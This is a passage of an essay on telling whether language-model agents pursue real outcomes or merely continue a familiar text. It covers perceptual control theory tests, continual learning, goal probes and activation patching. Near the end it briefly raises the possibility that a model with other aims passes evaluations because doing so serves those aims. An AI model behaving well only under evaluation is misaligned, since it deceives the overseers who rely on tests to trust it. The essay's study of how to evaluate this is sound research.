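The scores show that a model with fixed weights can revise its beliefs and plans in response to what happens, but training also played a part. Between March and September, companies released new models with different weights, and something in their training made the later ones far better at learning within a session. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed aims. An airline, by contrast, can change its rules overnight, and a model couldn't learn the second week's rule during the first week, however careful it was.

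### The same mistake next month

An agent that has mastered a game starts from nothing in its next session unless something carries over, such as notes. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 that won every level of the public games and wrote manuals for them. An agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash then learned from those manuals and scored 96.42, so what the first agent learned carried over to another company's model as well as to another session. The report comes from a software vendor's blog, and manuals for a game are most useful for playing that same game.

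Advice that works for one task may be useless for another. The Decoder reports a test in which researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside a program they had designed by hand for a game they knew. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The woman's agent could have the same problem if it had a detailed file on one airline and she flew with another.

An agent can also write its own instructions as it goes. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports an agent that updates its skills during a session. That agent scored 20.54% on the public games for $774, while another agent using the same model scored 8.25% for $5,674. Both agents revised their skills as they played, so the comparison shows that how an agent revises its skills matters, but it doesn't measure how much an agent gains from revising them.

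Sutton and Javed think that notes will never be enough. Their argument, the big world hypothesis, is that the world contains far more than any agent can store, including other agents as complicated as itself. Whatever a company teaches a model in advance will therefore be a rough approximation, and the model has to keep adjusting it to its own part of the world. For example, no training data includes the woman's preferences or her airline's habits. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously.

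Javed told Sequoia Capital that the obvious remedy, updating the weights after every event, damages what the model already knows. To see why, suppose a model estimates the chance that a second request will work as $s + u$, where $s$ is a weight shared by all airlines and $u$ is a weight for one airline. At first $s = 0.6$ and $u = 0$. A second request to that airline fails, so the error is $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$, and each weight changes by its step size times the error.

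| Step size for $s$ / for $u$ | New estimate for this airline | New estimate for every other airline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 / 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

With equal step sizes, one failure halves the model's estimate even for airlines it has no new evidence about. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. With a tiny step size for the shared weight, the failure changes almost only the estimate for the airline involved.

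Sutton's proposed cure starts from the same idea. Every weight would have its own step size, which the system would also learn. He would also keep adding units with random weights, so that the network always has new ones to learn with. He and his colleagues published an algorithm that does this, continual backprop, in *Nature*. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but expects that combining the two methods well will take the next couple of years. Javed thinks a model would have to learn from scratch with these methods, rather than have them added later, because it needs to acquire good step sizes along with its knowledge.

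Changing the weights also doesn't ensure that a model generalises the right lesson. Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, makes a network generalise well. It finds a solution to the problems it has seen, and if several fit, it may settle on one that fails elsewhere. After one refusal on a Friday, an agent that updated its weights might learn to avoid that airline, or Fridays, or second requests. A note has the advantage that the woman can read and correct it.

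Any lasting lesson can also go out of date. If the airline starts releasing cancelled seats an hour later, an agent that has learned never to ask twice will miss them in every session. Javed thinks a learning system should be able to recover the way people do after losing proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking depended on that sense, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

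## Tests that could tell the two pictures apart

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, built a test on the fact that an agent can reach the same goal by different means, as when someone relearns to walk by watching her feet. According to his theory, people and animals act to keep what they sense close to some preferred state. To find out what an agent is trying to achieve, an experimenter disturbs one thing after another and sees which changes the agent resists.

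The dispute about language models needs such a test because either picture can explain a single good response. If the woman's agent finds her another flight, it may be steering towards her arrival in New York (the outcome picture) or writing what an assistant in such a log would do next (the story picture). The two pictures predict different behaviour only when an experimenter separates the outcome from the text that usually goes with it.

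### What the agent keeps stable

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set out the test for the controlled variable in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Guess what the agent is keeping stable.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do to it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual effect with the expected one.
4. If the actual effect is much smaller, find out what opposes the disturbance and how the agent senses the variable.
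5. Block that sense. If the variable stays stable anyway, the agent must be sensing it in some other way.

Suppose an agent manages a shop's stock of lamps and seems to keep it at 100. An experimenter removes 40. The stock would stay at 60 if nothing opposed the removal, but it rises to 95. The agent has offset the loss of 35 of the 40 lamps, or 87.5%.

In Powers (1978), *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, this share depends on the loop gain $G$, which measures how strongly a deviation produces an opposing effect:

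$$\text{share offset} = \frac{G}{1+G}$$

An agent that offsets 87.5% has a gain of 7. People in Powers's experiments, who used a handle to hold a moving bar still on a screen, typically had a gain of at least 30, so they offset at least about 97%.

One disturbance isn't enough to identify the goal. The agent may be correcting towards 100 and falling a little short, or it may have a rule to keep at least 95 lamps in stock. Further disturbances separate the two:

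| Disturbance | Stock if the agent corrects towards 100 with a gain of 7 | Stock if the agent only keeps at least 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 removed | 95 | 95 |
| 80 removed | 90 | 95 |
| 40 added | 105 | 140 |

An agent that acts in turns can also have the right goal and fail the test because it overcorrects. Suppose the agent aims, at each turn, for a total of seven lamps put back for every one missing. With 60 in stock and 40 missing, it puts back 280, which brings the stock to 340, and its next correction is even larger in the other direction. Powers showed that such a system settles only if it moves just part of the way to its target total at each turn. If this agent moves one-eighth of the way, the stock settles at 95 after one turn. If it moves a quarter of the way, the stock swings between 130 and 60 forever. An evaluator who saw those swings might wrongly conclude that the agent didn't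 care about the stock.

A disturbance can also help the agent. In one of Powers's examples, an animal gets a food pellet for every $n$ presses of a lever. If it is keeping its supply at $q^*$ pellets an hour and the experimenter adds $d$ free ones, it should press $n(q^*-d)$ times an hour. With invented figures of $n=5$ and $q^*=10$, it should press 50 times an hour without free food, 30 times with four free pellets, and not at all with ten. Powers reports that animals do stop pressing when the free food reaches the level they had been maintaining.

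A similar test could be run on the woman's agent. Suppose a colleague books her a seat while the agent is still searching, and the ticket appears in her account. An agent that is working to get her to her destination should check the ticket and stop. One that only continues a log full of flight searches may book a second seat, although the same persistence would be enough to pass the falling-tower task.

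### Why watching isn't enough

Reading an agent's log may mislead us about what it is trying to do, even if it seems easier than other methods. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) showed how badly people can misjudge someone's goal by watching their behavior. Two people each held a pen in one loop of a knotted rubber band, above a whiteboard with a dot on it. One of them, the volunteer, had instructions to keep the knot over the dot, which meant moving the opposite way whenever the other person's pen moved. Viewers watched a short video and guessed the instruction.

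In the first study, none of the 102 viewers found the answer. In an online version, 26 of 203 did. Many thought the volunteer had to draw something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a third study, only 5 of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot closely found the answer, compared with 4 of the 39 who had to watch the pen.

Willett and colleagues then wrote a computer model programmed only to keep the knot in place. It reproduced 97% of the variation in the volunteer's pen movements, so the drawing was a side effect. An agent's log contains many side effects too. If every airline page also offers hotels, the log of a search for flights will look like a search for hotels.

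Statistics can be just as misleading. In Powers's 1979 experiment, the person at the handle could see the cursor but not the disturbance acting on it. The handle's position had a correlation of about 0.995 in magnitude with the disturbance and only about 0.1 with the cursor, because the person kept the cursor nearly still. An analyst looking for the variable that best predicts an agent's actions could therefore discard the one the agent was keeping stable.

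The agent's instructions don't establish which goal it is pursuing, either. In *Just Following Instructions*, Marken warns that an instructor can't assume people are controlling what they were told to control. In his demonstration, someone seems to be controlling the size of a disk, but when a second disk changes, it turns out that she is controlling the relation between the two. Similarly, an agent told to get the woman to New York might be working to include a booking reference in its final message. As long as references come with valid tickets, nobody can tell which goal it has. If the airline issues a reference and then withdraws the ticket, the two goals require different actions.

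### Four controls

The test for the controlled variable shows what an agent keeps stable, but not whether it does so by following events or by following a familiar text. Four experimental controls could help tell which. The predictions below are for the simplest form of each picture.

| Control | Outcome picture | Story picture | Run on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state of the world, different history of the agent's own actions | The next action is the same | The next action resembles the earlier ones | Yes |
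| Observations replayed from another run | The agent loses control of the outcome, and a capable one notices that its actions have no effect | The agent carries on much as before while the replies look plausible | Not in the studies discussed here |
| A story that points one way while observations point the other | The agent follows the observations | The agent follows the story | In part |
| A disturbance unlike those in training | The agent finds a response that works, within its abilities | The agent gives the usual response to a setback that looks similar | In part |

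**Different histories.** This test compares a model's actions after two different histories. The experiments with planted errors and inherited drift did this, and the results were mixed, because some models followed the record and others hardly did. Both histories have to contain the same evidence about the world, or a different action may be reasonable. Wan and colleagues compared long and short histories that don't meet this condition, because the long ones held more observations. When collecting training examples, they also discarded the cases in which both histories led to the same action, so the remaining pairs can't show how often history matters. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so an experimenter would need to know how often two runs from an identical history differ.

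**Replayed observations.** In a normal run, the airline's replies depend on what the agent asks for. In a replay, the agent instead receives replies recorded from another agent's run, so its actions can't affect what it reads. This resembles Powers's step of blocking a system's senses. In his example, motors tilt a statue's base to keep it from being pushed over. The investigator covers a nearby photocell, which turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists. A push tilts the statue only after he disconnects four strain gauges in the base.

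If an agent did equally well with live and replayed replies, its success would not have depended on the replies. That could happen in a task so predictable that a fixed script would work. But losing control in a replay isn't evidence of much sophistication, since a thermostat that received last week's temperatures would lose control too. It would be more informative to check whether the agent says that the replies no longer fit its requests. Everitt and colleagues came closest to this when they replaced a fifth of an agent's actions with random ones, but the agent still received truthful reports of what had happened.

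**Story against observation.** The determined traveller on the night bus to Seattle was imaginary, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild real case. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal square. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

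In one version, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent collected it in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a stock story element drew the agent away from what the grid showed, but only weakly. Without the door, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and on the grid with two routes, passing through the key's square didn't lengthen the route.

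**Unfamiliar disturbances.** Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure that a disturbance is new to a model. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. This counts against the idea that the agent knew only certain layouts. The agent did much worse when they hid every square except those it had come near. It retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen.

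GPT-5.1 Thinking had most of the same problems with fog, though the researchers didn't see it try to run into walls. Both models reasoned mainly about the current square and almost never mentioned earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues think such mazes were too unlike the problems the models had trained on. The story picture predicts these failures, but a lack of skill at mazes would also explain them. Scores on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, so later models might also do better in the fog.

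In all these grids, the layout changed between runs but stayed fixed during each run, so the results provide no direct evidence about plan revision. Adding a wall across the agent's path after its fifth move would test this with only a small change to the experiment.

### Reading a goal from the activations

An agent's behaviour can also make it look less goal-directed than it is. If the woman's agent wrongly believes that the bus to Seattle leaves at noon, it may plan sensibly for noon and miss the bus. Researchers need some access to what an agent believes to tell bad planning from mistaken belief, and Arghal and colleagues looked for those beliefs in the model's activations.

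A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, without changing the model. They collect activations from many situations where they know the answer, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. Here the probe received activations from just before the model began its reasoning, plus the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

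The probe's map was right for about 70% of squares on most grid sizes, and for 75.7% at best. On the grids where it did best, a simpler, linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The first probe recovered walls poorly. It labelled the true goal square correctly 83 to 99% of the time, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, so that figure overstates its accuracy. When it was limited to a single goal square, its choice was on average less than two squares from the right one, even on the largest grids, which were 15 by 15.

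The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and on average 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but weaker than it sounds. On an open grid, two of the four directions often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a random move has a good chance of being right on any map. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one at nearly every size, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the agent acted on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by considering several likely positions for the agent and the goal. This may reflect the model's real uncertainty, but it also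 makes more moves count as right.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer plans, with the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a rough plan of the route towards the next move.

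They compare the 7.3% with random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. But routes contain straight stretches. Suppose each move repeats the one before it 70% of the time. A decoder that picked one direction at random and predicted it for all five moves would be right in $0.25 \times 0.7^4 \approx 6\%$ of cases, without any information about a plan. A fair baseline would account for how routes usually run. The one-move result doesn't have this problem, but a single move shows little planning.

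### From reading to changing

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The grid is in the prompt, so some trace of the goal's position has to be in the activations whether or not it affects the next move. Similarly, the photocell beside Powers's statue might have detected every tilt, but the balancing system didn't use its output. To find out whether the model uses the trace, researchers have to interfere with it.

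Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They inserted activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and checked whether the model's moves changed. Patching a single layer at the places where they had used probes to decode the map did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move.

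Those successes don't reveal much, because replacing everything the model computed about the grid is nearly the same as showing it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the move is nearly the same as giving it a different decision. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open. The information may be spread over many layers, and then a small edit would fail even if the model uses it.

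Other experiments have been more successful. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies in which models settle on a later word before writing the words that lead to it. In one of them, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model's activations contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote any of the second line. Without intervention, it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

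The changes affected the whole line, not only its last word, so the representation of the ending helped determine what came before it. This answers part of the worry raised by the game of twenty questions, since a model can evidently commit to something it hasn't yet written. In the first intervention, the model also behaved somewhat like James's frog, reaching a rhyme by another route when one was blocked.

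But a defender of the story picture can accept all of this. Writers plan their endings too, and a rhyme is a property of the text, which the model controls completely, so nothing in the world could frustrate the plan. In a closer parallel, an experimenter would write the first half of the second line in a way that rules out "rabbit", then check whether the representation of "habit" replaces that of "rabbit" before the model resumes writing. If it did, that would show a plan changing inside the model in response to text it didn't choose.

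Related evidence comes from a system that isn't a language model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained by reward to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They could decode the agent's planned moves, and editing the plans changed its behaviour. Reward training can therefore produce plans that guide action, at least in a small network with one kind of puzzle.

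In the corresponding experiment on the woman's agent, researchers would find the representation of her destination and change it from New York to Boston, while leaving New York in the log. If the agent then searched for flights to Boston, compared Boston airports and looked for Boston hotels, that one representation would be guiding many different actions. If only the next word changed, its influence would be much narrower.

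### A perfect imitation

Suppose a model only imitates an agent that revises its plans, but imitates it perfectly. It rebooks when a flight is cancelled, stops when a colleague has already booked, notices replayed replies and copes with disturbances nobody has seen before. It passes every behavioural test, including the four controls, because it does whatever the real agent would do. A proponent of the plot-extension argument can say that the tests show only how good the imitation is.

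This is true, but a model that reliably changes its plan when the facts require it does revise plans, whatever else is true of it. To imitate revision, the model has to produce the right action for whatever the airline says. If there are ten possible replies at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, far too many to store a continuation for each. The model has to compute its response from the replies and what they imply about seats and times. Similarly, the computer model of the rubber-band task imitated the volunteer by keeping the knot over the dot, so it would be odd to say that it only seemed to control the knot.

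Powers's mathematics explains why behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it. When a bird turns its head to follow an insect, any system that keeps the insect's image centred has to turn the head by the same amount. The match between the two movements therefore mostly reflects the geometry rather than the bird's nervous system. The better the control, the less we can learn from behaviour about how the system achieves it. Raising a system's gain tenfold, from 30 to 300, increases the share of a disturbance it offsets only from 96.8% to 99.7%.

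People would then agree that the system revises its plans, but they could still disagree about whether the goal belongs to the model or only to the character it plays, whether failure matters to the model, and whether the imitation will hold up in future tests. No one can run every test, so in practice a "perfect" imitation is one that has passed the tests so far. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with other aims might behave well under evaluation because doing so serves those aims.

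Internal evidence can help most with that last question. Suppose two agents have passed the same thousand trials. In the first, editing the representation of the destination changes the whole search, while editing the representation of the assistant's personality changes only the tone of its messages. In the second, making the assistant's character slightly more easily discouraged causes the agent to abandon the trip after the second obstacle. The second agent's pursuit of New York depends on the character it is playing, so there is good reason to expect trouble if a long, discouraging log ever changed that character. This difference matters to the woman even if both agents have always got her to her meetings.

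The question of whose goal it is would be harder to settle this way. As Berger and Dung observed about role-play, a representation found inside a model could belong to the model or to its character. Even the first agent's stable, causally effective representation of New York wouldn't show which one it belonged to. We would first need an account of what makes a goal belong to a system. On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, for example, the relevant evidence would be whether the system's own activity sustains its standards, which editing its activations wouldn't show.
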